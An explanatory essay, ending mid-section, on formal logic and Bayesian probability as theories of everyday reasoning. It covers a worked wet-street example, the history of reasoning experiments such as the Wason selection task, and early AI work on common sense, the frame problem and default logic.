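# Logic and Bayesian inference as accounts of everyday human reasoning

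## Rules of inference and Bayes' theorem, explained on one example

To reason is to draw a conclusion from premises, which are things taken as given. In daily life the premises are usually incomplete, such as a forecast, a neighbour's remark or a rule of thumb that holds on most days. Two branches of mathematics, formal logic and probability theory, have served as accounts of how people reason. Formal logic deals with statements that are true or false, and its rules lead from true statements to other true statements. Probability theory can also describe how confident a person is in a statement. This use is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. *Human Reasoning* (Over and Evans, 2024) describes how the psychology of reasoning moved from logic to probability. In the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists presupposed that classical logic was the only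 logical standard for good reasoning. From around 1990, a number of them began to focus on degrees of belief instead.

We can compare the two accounts with a small example. One morning, someone sees from the window that the street is wet and wonders whether it rained overnight.

### The wet street in propositional logic

Propositional logic works with whole statements, called propositions, each of which is either true or false. Let p be "it rained" and q be "the street is wet". Boolean connectives build longer propositions from these. "p and q" is true when both parts are true, "p or q" is true when at least one part is true, and "not-p" is true when p is false. In each case, the truth of the parts determines the truth of the whole. "Because" is different, since a person can know that it rained and that the street is wet without knowing whether the street is wet because it rained.

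In classical logic, "if p then q" is the material conditional, which is false only when p is true and q is false.

| It rained (p) | The street is wet (q) | If it rained, the street is wet | How this could come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | an ordinary rainy night |
| true | false | false | a shower that dried before dawn |
| false | true | true | a street-cleaning lorry |
| false | false | true | an ordinary dry night |

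The third column matches "not-p or q" line for line. People have long disputed whether the English word "if" behaves this way on nights without rain, so the table is best read for now as a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) also warns against reading the material conditional as "implies". One proposition implies another when the second is true under every condition in which the first is true. The facts about last night and this morning cannot establish that, since they cover only one set of conditions.

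We call an inference valid when no possible case combines true premises with a false conclusion. We can check this mechanically with a truth table by crossing out each line on which any premise is false, then seeing whether the conclusion is true on every remaining line. A table for two propositions has four lines, and a table for n propositions has 2^n.

Suppose the first premise is "if it rained, the street is wet". This rules out the case where it rained but the street has since dried. Logicians have names for the four obvious ways to add a second premise and draw a conclusion.

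| Inference | Second premise | Conclusion | Cases that remain | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | It rained | The street is wet | rainy night | yes |
| Modus tollens | The street is not wet | It did not rain | dry night | yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The street is wet | It rained | rainy night, cleaning lorry | no |
| Denying the antecedent | It did not rain | The street is not wet | cleaning lorry, dry night | no |

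Modus ponens and modus tollens are rules of inference. They let us draw a conclusion from the form of the premises alone, whatever p and q are about. The system that Gottlob Frege published in 1879 has five axioms and only two rules, modus ponens and a rule for substituting one formula for another. These are enough to prove every formula that is true on all lines of its truth table, and no others.

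The third row of the inferences applies to the person at the window. The premises are "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet". They are consistent with two cases, one with rain and one without, so the person cannot validly conclude from them either that it rained or that it did not.

Adding premises can make the inference valid. "If the street is wet, it rained" would turn it into modus ponens, but that premise is false in any town with a cleaning lorry. A more careful repair adds two premises, "either it rained or the lorry came" and "the lorry did not come", which together imply that it rained. But this only moves the doubt from the inference into the premises, because the person now has to be sure that the lorry did not come, that no pipe burst and that no neighbour hosed down a car.

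Most people would still consider a wet street a decent reason to think that it rained. The philosopher Schupbach, in *Bayesianism and Scientific Reasoning*, finds the same pattern in a respected scientific argument. Aristotle argued that a spherical earth would cast a circular shadow on the moon during an eclipse, that the shadow is circular, and that the earth is therefore spherical. As a deduction, this affirms the consequent, since a flat disc at the right angle would also cast a circular shadow. The premises are also questionable, because the shadow is only ever partly visible, its edge is fuzzy, and it falls on a curved surface with mountains. Schupbach concludes that an invalid argument can still be a good one if its premises make the conclusion more certain, and that a theory of inference should allow for this.

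Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. Everyday reasoning often lacks this property. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), a person infers rain from wet streets, then remembers that today is cleaning day and that the roofs are dry, and withdraws the inference.

### The wet street in probabilities

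The second treatment replaces "true" and "false" with degrees of belief, numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose that before looking out, the person gives rain a probability of 0.2. This is the prior. The person also needs two conditional probabilities, called the likelihoods. The first, P(wet|rain), is the probability that the street is wet given that it rained. It is 0.9 rather than 1 because the street may have dried after a shower. The second, P(wet|no rain), is 0.1 because lorries or hoses may have wet the street.

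Multiplying them out gives a degree of belief for each of the four cases in the truth table.

| Case | Calculation | Degree of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet street | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Rain, dry street | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| No rain, wet street | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 |
| No rain, dry street | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |

These numbers are coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, this requires that no case has a negative number, that the numbers sum to 1, and that the belief in any proposition is the sum of the numbers for the cases in which it is true. The belief that the street is wet is therefore 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26.

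What the person wants is the conditional probability in the other direction, P(rain|wet). Bayes' theorem supplies it in two lines, provided that P(wet) is not zero:

P(rain|wet) = P(rain and wet) / P(wet)

P(rain|wet) = P(wet|rain) × P(rain) / P(wet)

The first line is the definition of conditional probability. The second uses the same definition for P(wet|rain), which makes P(rain and wet) equal to P(wet|rain) × P(rain). With the numbers above, P(rain|wet) is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

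Bayes' theorem relates the beliefs a person holds at one time, in this case before looking out of the window, and anyone who accepts the axioms of probability has to accept it. Changing a belief requires a further principle, called conditionalization. Under this principle, a person who learns that the street is wet adopts their earlier value of P(rain|wet) as their new belief in rain. Their belief in rain rises from 0.2 to 0.69, which is called the posterior.

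We can do this without the formula by setting the probabilities of the two dry-street cases to zero and scaling up the other two until they sum to 1. The probability of rain with a wet street rises from 0.18 to about 0.69, and the probability of a wet street without rain rises from 0.08 to about 0.31. The first is still 2.25 times the second, because both cases include a wet street and seeing one gives no reason to change the ratio between them.

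Conditionalization requires P(rain|wet) to be the same after the observation as before it, a condition Over and Evans call invariance. If the person sees the wet street and also sees the cleaning lorry turning the corner, 0.69 is no longer the right figure. The lorry accounts for the water whether or not it rained, so the belief in rain should fall back towards 0.2. The axioms do not determine whether invariance holds, so the person has to judge that from the situation.

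The evidence may be uncertain. Suppose the light is poor and the person is only 80 per cent sure that the street is wet. A more general rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, averages the probability of rain given a wet street (0.69) and given a dry one (0.02 / 0.74, about 0.03), weighting each by how likely the person thinks it is that the street is wet or dry. The result is 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.03, or about 0.56.

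A wet street is nine times as likely after rain as without it, and this figure is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of rain, 1 to 4, by nine gives odds of 9 to 4, which is a probability of 0.69, as before. If P(wet|rain) is raised to 1, so that the conditional premise holds without exception as in the logical treatment, the posterior rises only to 0.71. If P(wet|rain) stays at 0.9 and P(wet|no rain) falls from 0.1 to 0.01, as it might in a town without a street-cleaning lorry, the posterior rises to 0.96. How strongly a wet street indicates rain therefore depends a good deal on how often other things wet the street, and the premise "if it rained, the street is wet" contains no information about that.

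The posterior also depends on the prior. In a desert town where rain falls on one night in fifty, the same likelihoods give a posterior of only 0.16. Bayesians disagree about where the prior should come from. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require it to be unbiased, which roughly means spreading belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to.

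Conditionalizing can also lead the person to retract a belief. Suppose the person now looks up and sees dry roofs, which, given that the street is wet, have a probability of 0.05 if it rained and 0.9 if it did not. Conditionalizing again lowers the belief in rain from 0.69 to 0.11. In one sense, probability also generalises logic, because the logical treatment corresponds to extreme probabilities. If P(wet|rain) is exactly 1, a dry street lowers the belief in rain to 0, which is modus tollens.

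### Three questions, and two ways of answering them

Neither calculation by itself describes how people think. Discussions of logic and probability often confuse three questions: how people reason, how they ought to reason, and how to build a machine that reasons.

Over and Evans report that when psychologists present the four conditional inferences with arbitrary letters and numbers, nearly everyone accepts modus ponens but only about 60 per cent accept modus tollens, although both are valid. Many people also accept the two invalid inferences, at rates that vary a lot from study to study.

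Such percentages cannot show that modus tollens is a bad inference, because whether an inference is good depends on how people ought to reason. Research on reasoning ties this question unusually closely to the question of how people do reason. Over and Evans point out that people are accused of irrationality for reasoning illogically, but not for forgetting a long list of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* traces the idea that logic prescribes how to think through Kant and Frege. The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted that the connection between logic and how people should think is straightforward, and *Three ways in which logic might be normative* (Steinberger, 2019) takes up his challenge. The difficulty arises, for example, when someone believes that it rained and that if it rained the street is wet, then looks out and sees that the street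 is dry. Modus ponens leads from the first two beliefs to the conclusion that the street is wet, but it does not determine which belief the person should give up.

Bayesians defend their norm of coherence with a well-known argument about betting. Suppose someone's belief in rain is 0.75 and their belief in no rain is 0.30, which sum to more than 1. If beliefs fix the prices at which a person will buy bets, this person will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if it rained and $30 for one that returns $100 if it did not. Exactly one bet pays out, so the person loses $5 either way. Some philosophers object that this is a practical reason for coherence, and they want one based on truth or evidence. Others doubt that beliefs fix betting prices, since a confident person may hate to gamble.

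The question about machines is answered by whether a method works. In 1940 Claude Shannon interpreted the letters of propositional logic as electrical circuits, with "and" for a connection in series and "or" for one in parallel. This made circuits much easier to design, regardless of whether people think in truth tables or should. Conversely, a truth table for forty propositions has more than a trillion lines, which may be a good reason for an engineer to check validity another way, but not to change the definition of validity.

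The vision scientist David Marr distinguished between the problem that a mind or machine solves (the computational level) and the steps and representations it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level). Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use this distinction to argue that logic and grammar can be good descriptions of the problems people face even if neither brains nor artificial neural networks solve those problems by manipulating symbols.

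Bayes' theorem can be read in the same two ways. It might give the best answer to the wet-street problem, 0.69, or its multiplication and division might be what the person does. Someone who remembers a hundred mornings in this street could reach 0.69 without using a prior, a likelihood or the theorem. Suppose it had rained before 20 of those mornings, and the street was wet on 18 of the 20 and on 8 of the other 80. The person would only need to recall the 26 wet mornings and notice that 18 followed rain. An experiment that recorded only the final answer could not distinguish this person from one who did the calculation.

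The boundary between the levels is not always sharp. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of resource-rational analysis, which applies the idea of a best solution to the steps a rational agent would use to solve a problem. For someone late for work, the best procedure might be to recall three wet mornings and go with what was true of most of them.

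## Logic as the laws of thought, and the experiments that contradicted it, 1854 to 1994

The belief that logic describes how people think is older than experimental psychology. In 1854 the English mathematician George Boole published *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought*. His stated aim was to find the fundamental laws of the mental operations people use to reason, and to write them down as a calculus.

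### Boole's algebra

In Boole's notation, a letter stands for a class of things. If x is the class of white things and y is the class of sheep, then xy is the class of white sheep. White sheep and sheep that are white are the same animals, so xy = yx, just as with numbers. But picking the white things out of the white things leaves the white things, so x² = x, which is true of only two numbers, 0 and 1. Boole used 0 for the empty class and 1 for the class of everything, so 1 − x is the class of everything not in x.

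Ordinary algebra then produces principles of logic. Rearranging x = x² gives x(1 − x) = 0, so nothing is both x and not x. Syllogisms, Aristotle's two-premise arguments about classes, can be derived the same way, whatever the letters stand for. If all x are y, picking the y's out of the x's removes nothing, so x = xy. If all y are z, then y = yz. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = xyz, and since xy is x, this simplifies to x = xz, which means all x are z.

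Boole also let letters stand for propositions, as in "If the sun is totally eclipsed, the stars will become visible". He wanted a general method for deriving everything that any number of premises imply about any chosen terms. Traditional logic could remove one linking term from a pair of premises. Burris (2022), in *Annotated Logic Chapters from Boole’s Algebra of Logic*, notes that Boole never proved that his method finds everything the premises imply. The algebra also fails on some simple arguments, such as "all men are animals, therefore all heads of men are heads of animals".

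Six of the book's 22 chapters are about probability, which Boole did not regard as a competitor to logic. Someone who knows how likely rain and thunder are, and wants the probability of "rain or thunder", must first use logic to divide that event into rain with thunder, rain without thunder, and thunder without rain. They can then use arithmetic to add the three probabilities.

Boole thought that the laws of physics need many observations to support them and never become quite certain, whereas we can see a law of thought with certainty in a single example. Yet in the book's last chapter Boole admitted that people constantly break the laws of thought. Because planets never depart from the law of gravitation in this way, he concluded that the mathematical laws of reasoning are "the laws of right reasoning only". The philosopher Patton reads Boole as saying that the laws of thought gain their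 authority over thinkers when they are confined to mathematical reasoning. Burris judged that Boole "offered no significant insight into the workings of the mind".

### Frege against psychology, and Piaget for it

People constantly break the laws of logic, and Boole claimed to know them without observing anyone, so they hardly look like laws of psychology. Gottlob Frege, who published the two-rule system in 1879, thought they were not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) describes the opposing camp, which drew on John Stuart Mill. For Mill, the principle that a statement and its negation cannot both be true was a generalisation from experience, based on the fact that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other. The German philosopher Benno Erdmann went further and suggested that the laws of logic might hold only relative to the human species.

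Frege replied that this confuses being true with being taken to be true. Psychology can discover the conditions under which people accept an inference, but their acceptance does not make it valid. Even if everyone concluded from a wet street that it had rained, the inference would be invalid, because a cleaning lorry could have wet the street. For Frege, the laws of logic describe truth. They govern how people should think only in the way that any truth does, by being something one ought to accept. In a fragment of 1897, translated in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege compared the movement of molecules in the brain to eddies in a river. Neither an eddy nor a brain process, considered merely as a process, is true or false.

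If Frege is right, no experiment on people can count against logic, because logic alone predicts nothing about them. A prediction requires the further claim that people follow logic, which is usually credited to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In a book with Bärbel Inhelder, published in French in 1955 and in English in 1958, he argued that children's thinking passes through stages and ends, in adolescence, with "formal operations", the ability to reason abstractly and hypothetically.

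Winstanley explains in *Jean Piaget on Reasoning and Logic* how this was supposed to work. Two statements, p and q, can combine in four ways: both true, only p true, only q true, or neither true. Each combination either occurs or does not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible relations between p and q. "If p then q" is the relation in which every combination occurs except p without q. Inhelder and Piaget imagined an adolescent watching an object that keeps stopping and starting while a bulb goes on and off. The adolescent suspects that the light makes the object stop, so checks whether the bulb ever lights up without the object stopping. To test the reverse idea, that the stopping turns on the light, the adolescent looks for a stop without a light.

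Scholars disagree about how much logic Piaget's theory puts in people's heads. Psychologists often quote the English edition's sentence that "reasoning is nothing more than the propositional calculus itself". Winstanley prefers another translation, "the calculus embodied in propositional operations", and argues that Piaget never claimed that people have rules of inference in their heads. Piaget's operations turn one of the 16 relations into another, and the result can be false even when the original is true. *The Nature of Propositional Deduction* suggests that Piaget's theory may have disappeared from the debate because psychologists regarded it as an outdated forerunner of theories based on formal rules. The translation matters less for the experiments, because on either reading someone who has reached the final stage and wants to test "if p then q" should look for p without q.

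### Four cards

According to *Précis of Bayesian Rationality* (Oaksford and Chater, 2009), the British psychologist Peter Wason set out to verify Piaget's picture of the adult mind and found people "surprisingly and systematically illogical". In his best-known test, from 1966, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

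Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other can break the rule, so the correct choice is to turn over every card that could have both.

| Card | Could the hidden side break the rule? | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| E | Yes, if it is an odd number | yes |
| K | No, the rule covers only vowels | no |
| 4 | No, an even number is allowed with any letter | no |
| 7 | Yes, if it is a vowel | yes |

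Fewer than one in ten adults in the experiment chose E and 7. The most common choices are E and 4, or E alone. Nearly everyone sees that E matters, which corresponds to modus ponens, but most people miss 7, which corresponds to modus tollens. Wason attributed this to confirmation bias, in which people pick cards that could agree with the rule and overlook those that could refute it. Turning over the 7 uses the same reasoning as looking for a light without a stop.

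The result depends on what the rule is about. People do much better when they have to enforce the rule, as with a minimum drinking age. This is hard for an account based on form alone to explain, because replacing the letters and numbers with ages and drinks doesn't change the form.

### Judging whether a conclusion follows

People test a rule in the card task, but in hundreds of other experiments they had to judge arguments. Over and Evans describe the standard method for these experiments. Experimenters excluded anyone with training in logic because they wanted to measure a natural ability. They told participants to assume the premises were true, however arbitrary or unbelievable, and asked whether a conclusion necessarily followed. They rarely explained what "necessarily" meant.

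A typical problem with conditionals begins "if the letter is A, then the number is 4". The 60 per cent figure for modus tollens comes from problems like this, where modus tollens is the step from "the number is not 4" to "the letter is not A". Several studies report 100 per cent for modus ponens.

Syllogisms are harder. There are 256 forms, of which 24 are valid under Aristotle's rules. Over and Evans know of only one published study, from 1999, that presented every combination, using letters in place of real categories. Participants accepted about 72 per cent of the conclusions that followed, about 45 per cent of those that the premises allowed but did not guarantee, and 10 per cent of those that the premises ruled out. So they were responding to the logic to some degree. Their typical mistake was to treat a possible conclusion as a necessary one. When the experimenters asked another group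 whether the same conclusions were merely possible, acceptance rose for all three kinds, as if participants took "possible" to be a more cautious way of saying "necessary".

Realistic content creates a different problem. In 1983 Evans, Barston and Pollard gave people syllogisms in a two-by-two design, with valid or invalid arguments leading to believable or unbelievable conclusions. One of the invalid arguments went roughly like this:

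- Nothing addictive is cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.
- So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

Of the participants, 71 per cent called it valid. Only 10 per cent said the same of this one:

- No millionaire works hard.
- Some rich people work hard.
- So some millionaires are not rich.

The two arguments have the same invalid form. We can check this by imagining a world where every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette and the cheap cigarettes are not addictive. In that world, the first argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. The second argument is easier to check because everyone already knows that all millionaires are rich.

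Psychologists call this effect belief bias and have replicated it many times. Participants still accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones overall, and the believability of the conclusion mattered more when the argument was invalid. The same person followed logic on some problems and belief on others.

### Henle's defence

In 1962 the psychologist Mary Henle defended the idea that people are logical. She argued that experimenters who mark an answer wrong assume the participant reasoned from the premises as written. If the participant interpreted the premises differently, or added one without saying so, the answer may follow logically. Henle still held this view in 1978: "I have never found errors which could unambiguously be attributed to faulty reasoning."

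This defence works well for the invalid conditional inferences. People often say "if" when they mean "if and only if". A parent who says "if you tidy your room, you can watch a film" usually also means that the child can't watch one otherwise. On that reading, both supposed fallacies are valid.

| Inference | Valid if "if" means "if"? | Valid if "if" means "if and only if"? | How many accept it |
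|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | yes | yes | nearly everyone |
| Modus tollens | yes | yes | about 60 per cent |
| Affirming the consequent | no | yes | many, but it varies |
| Denying the antecedent | no | yes | many, but it varies |

Modus tollens is where the defence breaks down, since it is valid in both columns. Over and Evans conclude that no plausible reading explains why people find it difficult, and we can put the point more strongly. Modus ponens fails only if "if p then q" can be true while p is true and q is false. Modus tollens fails in exactly the same case. So as long as statements are simply true or false, no rereading of "if" can make one of these inferences valid and the other invalid. A defender of Henle would have to say that two people in five misread "the number is not 4", a sentence with very little in it to misread. (Degrees of belief can separate the two inferences,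 but then validity is no longer what people are being logical about.)

Belief bias fits the defence better. A participant who adds the true premise "some addictive things are not cigarettes" can validly draw the conclusion about addictive things, because it restates that premise. But the instructions were to assume the given premises and decide what follows from them, so this participant has not done the task. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning is debatable. Over and Evans think that being unable to set aside one's beliefs at a psychologist's request cannot in itself be irrational. They also describe a 2010 experiment with conditionals, which suggests that some people can set their beliefs aside. Under strict instructions to assume the premises, only participants with lower scores on a test of general intelligence let their disbelief in the conditional affect their answers. When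 the experimenters asked instead how much people believed the conclusion, disbelief in the conditional affected answers at every level of ability.

On the card task, misreading the rule as "if and only if" is not enough to justify choosing E and 4. A consonant with an even number would then break the rule too, so one would have to turn over all four cards, which few people do. The participant must also misread the rule as running only from the visible side to the hidden one. Someone could make both misreadings at once. However, the logician Johan van Benthem tells of a psychologist who said that every participant they had met understood the logical solution once it was explained and agreed that it was correct. One might expect people who had reasoned faultlessly from another reading to protest, although the explanation may also have changed how they read the rule.

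If a participant's answer is the only evidence of how they understood the premises, some set of premises will always make that answer valid, and no answer could count as a mistake. The defence that participants reasoned validly from their own interpretation can be tested when there are few enough possible interpretations to check each one, as with modus tollens.

### Rules in the head

Martin Braine, Lance Rips and others accepted that people make mistakes in reasoning and developed a theory, known as mental logic, to predict which ones. In this theory, people have rules of inference in their heads, but not the full set found in a textbook. Some rules are simple and direct, and people apply them without effort as part of understanding language. For example, they infer p from "p and q", and they use modus ponens, which mental logicians regard as part of the meaning of "if".

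There is no such rule for modus tollens. To get from "if the letter is A, the number is 4" and "the number is not 4" to "the letter is not A", a person has to construct an indirect proof:

1. Suppose that the letter is A.
2. Apply modus ponens to the supposition and the conditional, which gives "the number is 4".
3. Notice that this contradicts the premise that the number is not 4.
4. Reject the supposition, and conclude that the letter is not A.

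Each step is easy, but the person has to think of supposing something nobody has asserted, keep it in mind while drawing a consequence from it, and then give it up. Someone who fails to do this will say that nothing follows, which explains the gap between nearly 100 per cent and about 60 per cent.

No rule in the set produces the invalid inferences, so they need another explanation. Braine argued that people, as in conversation, take a speaker who says "if" to be hinting at "only if", and then apply sound rules to what they think the speaker meant. Henle had made the same defence, but Braine limited it to the cases where it works.

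### Possibilities in the head

Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne denied that people have rules of inference in their heads. In their theory, people imagine possibilities, called mental models, in which the premises are true, and look for one in which the conclusion is false. If there is no such counterexample, the inference is valid. This is close to checking a truth table, except that people start with as few lines as they can.

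For "if the letter is A, the number is 4", the starting point is a single explicit model, with an A and a 4, plus a mental note that there may be other possibilities. Modus ponens is then immediate: the letter is A, and the only model with an A in it also has a 4. Modus tollens takes longer:

1. The premise "the number is not 4" rules out the one explicit model. At this stage nothing seems to follow, and many people stop.
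2. Those who continue fill in the other possibilities that the conditional allows: a letter other than A with a 4, and a letter other than A with some other number.
3. The premise rules out the possibility with a 4.
4. In the one that remains, the letter is not A.

In this theory, reasoning is difficult because a person who has to keep several possibilities in working memory is likely to lose track of one. The theory also explains the fallacies without appealing to conversation. A person who has considered only the first model, which pairs A with 4, will conclude that the letter is A when told that the number is 4. The first model also matches the popular choice in the card task, because it contains a vowel and an even number but nothing that would draw attention to the 7.

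Belief bias is easier to explain with models than with rules, because rules apply in the same way whatever the argument is about. Several psychologists have suggested that people look harder for a counterexample when they dislike the conclusion. The conclusion that some millionaires are not rich gives them a reason to keep looking, while the conclusion about cigarettes does not.

The 60 per cent figure does not favour either theory, because both predict that modus tollens will be harder than modus ponens and both attribute the difficulty to extra mental work. As one would expect, people who score higher on tests of general intelligence are better at rejecting the two invalid inferences when the problems use letters and numbers. But Over and Evans report that the same people accept modus tollens *less* often. If the difficulty came from a long proof or a crowded working memory, they should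 accept it more often. Perhaps lower-scoring participants expect p and q to go together, so when one is missing they assume the other is too, which gives the right answer to modus tollens for a bad reason. Over and Evans mention this possibility but say that it does not explain the full pattern of results.

Mental logic and mental models theorists both largely kept the experimenters' standard for correct answers. They counted it as a mistake when a participant declined to draw modus tollens or turned over the 4, and they tried to explain how the mistake arose. In 1994 Oaksford and Chater challenged that standard, arguing that turning over the 4 could be a rational choice for someone trying to learn whether a rule holds in an uncertain world.

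## Common sense written as logic, and conclusions that must be withdrawn, 1958 to 2008

While psychologists were asking whether people reason by logic, some computer scientists hoped that logic could give a machine common sense. In 1958, at a symposium in Teddington, near London, the American computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker. It would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and decide what to do by proving things from them. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself a wide range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and what people tell it. Anyone could improve such a program by telling it something new, without rewriting it.

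In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The premises include the facts that the desk and the car are at home, that the home and the airport are in the same county, and that a person can walk around a home and drive around a county. The relation "at" is transitive, so a person at the desk is also at home. From these premises, the program should prove that the first step is to walk to the car.

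The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, called McCarthy's idea half-baked. He pointed out that if "at" means "close to", it cannot be transitive, or everything would be close to everything else. Whether to walk to the car also depends on the time of the flight, the price of a taxi and thousands of other things. Above all, a machine with millions of facts in its memory would have to pick out the few that matter for this trip, and McCarthy had left that for another paper. McCarthy answered that "at" meant the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it, and that the logic was meant to be faultless even though nobody could guarantee the premises. He expected the conceptual difficulties to appear in toy examples, and thought solving them there would make larger problems easy to handle. Bar-Hillel thought realistic problems were harder by many orders of magnitude.

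### The frame problem

McCarthy was right that toy examples would expose conceptual difficulties. In 1969, he and Patrick Hayes described one such difficulty using the example of someone looking up a telephone number.

Suppose Ann has a telephone and a phone book, and Bob is at home and listed in the book. We give the program two rules:

1. If a person has a phone book and looks up someone listed in it, that person then knows the number.
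2. If a person knows the number, has a telephone and dials, and the other party is at home, the two are then in conversation.

Ann should obviously look up the number and dial it. But the second rule applies after she has looked it up, and the premises describe the situation before that.

| What Ann needs after the look-up | Can the program prove it? |
|---|---|
| She knows the number | yes, by the first rule |
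| She has a telephone | no, only that she had one before |
| Bob is at home | no, only that he was at home before |

The premises don't rule out that the telephone vanished while Ann was looking up the number. We can add the axioms that people who have a telephone still have it after looking up a number, and that looking up a number does not make anyone leave home. But with n actions and m facts that can change, we may need almost n × m axioms, mostly for facts that an action leaves unchanged. This is called the frame problem. A program with 100 actions and 1,000 facts could need nearly 100,000 such axioms.

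An axiom that no action ever changes anything beyond its usual effects would be false. In an example from Oaksford and Chater, turning a cup upside down normally has no effect on the burglar alarm or on how many people are in the street. If the cup is valuable and stands in an alarmed glass case, turning it over may affect both. They also point out that the difficulty extends beyond actions. Someone who learned about football and philosophy from the same acquaintance may start to doubt what they were told about philosophy after finding that the information about football was wrong.

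The second rule also has exceptions. Someone may have inked out Bob's number, the telephone system may be out of order, or Bob may fall ill. McCarthy and Hayes saw that they could always think of another exception. They tentatively suggested adding an operator meaning "normally" to the logic, and warned that it might prove useless. They decided against attaching a probability to every sentence, partly because people seldom have the information needed to choose the numbers.

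### Minsky's criticism

In 1958 McCarthy named Marvin Minsky as his partner in designing the advice taker. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), Minsky argued that such systems would not work, because they completely separate facts from the rules for drawing conclusions.

One of his examples is a program that must not cross the road if a car is coming. It cannot wait until it has proved that no car is coming, because such a proof is rarely available, and knowing about blind driveways and racing cars makes one even harder to find. In PLANNER, a programming language of the time, the program could instead try for a limited time to prove that a car *was* coming, and cross if it failed. Pure classical logic does not allow this step, because failing to prove something does not prove its opposite.

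Minsky also objected to monotonicity, the property that new axioms can only add conclusions. This leaves no direct way to specify which conclusions the system should not draw. If we add axioms about what is relevant, the system still derives all the irrelevant conclusions, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy". For example, we want to infer that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C, but after enough steps everything is near everything else, as Bar-Hillel had complained. People avoid this by applying the rule only a few times.

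He did not consider consistency desirable in a system that is still learning, since no person is ever completely consistent and what matters is how one deals with a conflict. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a single contradiction. Oaksford and Chater's example of a drinks machine can illustrate the problem. Suppose a program contains the rule "if you put 50p in the machine, you get a coke". It puts in 50p, and no can appears.

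1. You get a coke (modus ponens).
2. You do not get a coke (observation).
3. You get a coke or the moon is cheese (this follows from line 1, because "or" needs only one true part).
4. The moon is cheese (lines 2 and 3).

By the same steps, the program can prove anything at all.

We could call the rule "if you put in 50p, you get a coke" false, because the machine may be empty or the coin may stick. Oaksford and Chater reply that almost every everyday conditional would then be false, and it would be hard to explain why people find them so useful. We could instead write the exceptions into the rule, so that you get a coke if you put in 50p, the power is on, the machine is not empty, and the coin does not stick. But then the program cannot conclude that you will get a coke until it has proved every one of these conditions, which is the same problem that kept it from crossing the road.

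### Default logic

In 1980 *Artificial Intelligence* published a special issue on nonmonotonic logics, which allow a program to draw a conclusion and later withdraw it. The Canadian computer scientist Raymond Reiter contributed default logic. It keeps the whole of classical logic and adds rules such as this one:

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

A default rule consists of a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion, in that order. If x is a bird, and "x flies" is consistent with everything else in the program's final set of beliefs, the program concludes that x flies. Nobody has to list the exceptions or prove that none applies.

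Reiter called a complete set of conclusions an extension. It contains the facts, everything that follows from them by classical logic, and the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is in the set and whose justification is consistent with the set. Everything in it must be derivable from the facts using those defaults.

Suppose the program knows only that Tweety is a bird. Nothing contradicts "Tweety flies", so the default applies and the single extension contains that conclusion. Now we add that Tweety is a penguin, that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies. "Tweety does not fly" now follows by classical logic. This contradicts the default's justification, so the default is blocked and the new premises have removed the earlier conclusion. Oaksford (2015), in *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm*, observes that people may not notice they have made such an inference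 until they are told that Tweety is an ostrich and feel mildly surprised.

Defaults can conflict. In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not pacifists, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If the program applies the first default, it concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, which blocks the second. If it starts with the second, it reaches the opposite conclusion. The defaults therefore produce two extensions, and default logic does not favour either. The program can choose one, or it can accept only the conclusions that both contain, which leaves open whether Nixon was a pacifist and seems reasonable in his case.

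It is less reasonable for penguins. Suppose we soften the strict rule to "penguins normally do not fly", to allow for a rare penguin that flies. The two defaults about Tweety now conflict in the same way, and Tweety flies in one of the two extensions. People easily resolve the conflict by preferring the penguin rule, because it is more specific. In default logic, we have to add that preference by hand, for example by adding "x is not a penguin" to the justification of the bird rule. We then start to rebuild the list of exceptions that defaults were meant to avoid.

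### The Yale shooting problem

Defaults seemed to offer a short solution to the frame problem. Instead of 100,000 axioms, we could write one default: a fact that holds before an action normally holds after it. In 1986, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott at Yale University tested this on a story with three actions. Fred is alive at the start, and someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at him. The story includes the rule that shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him.

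Obviously Fred dies. But the logic permits two histories:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended history | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun loaded, Fred alive | Fred dead |
| Unintended history | gun loaded, Fred alive | gun *unloaded*, Fred alive | Fred alive |

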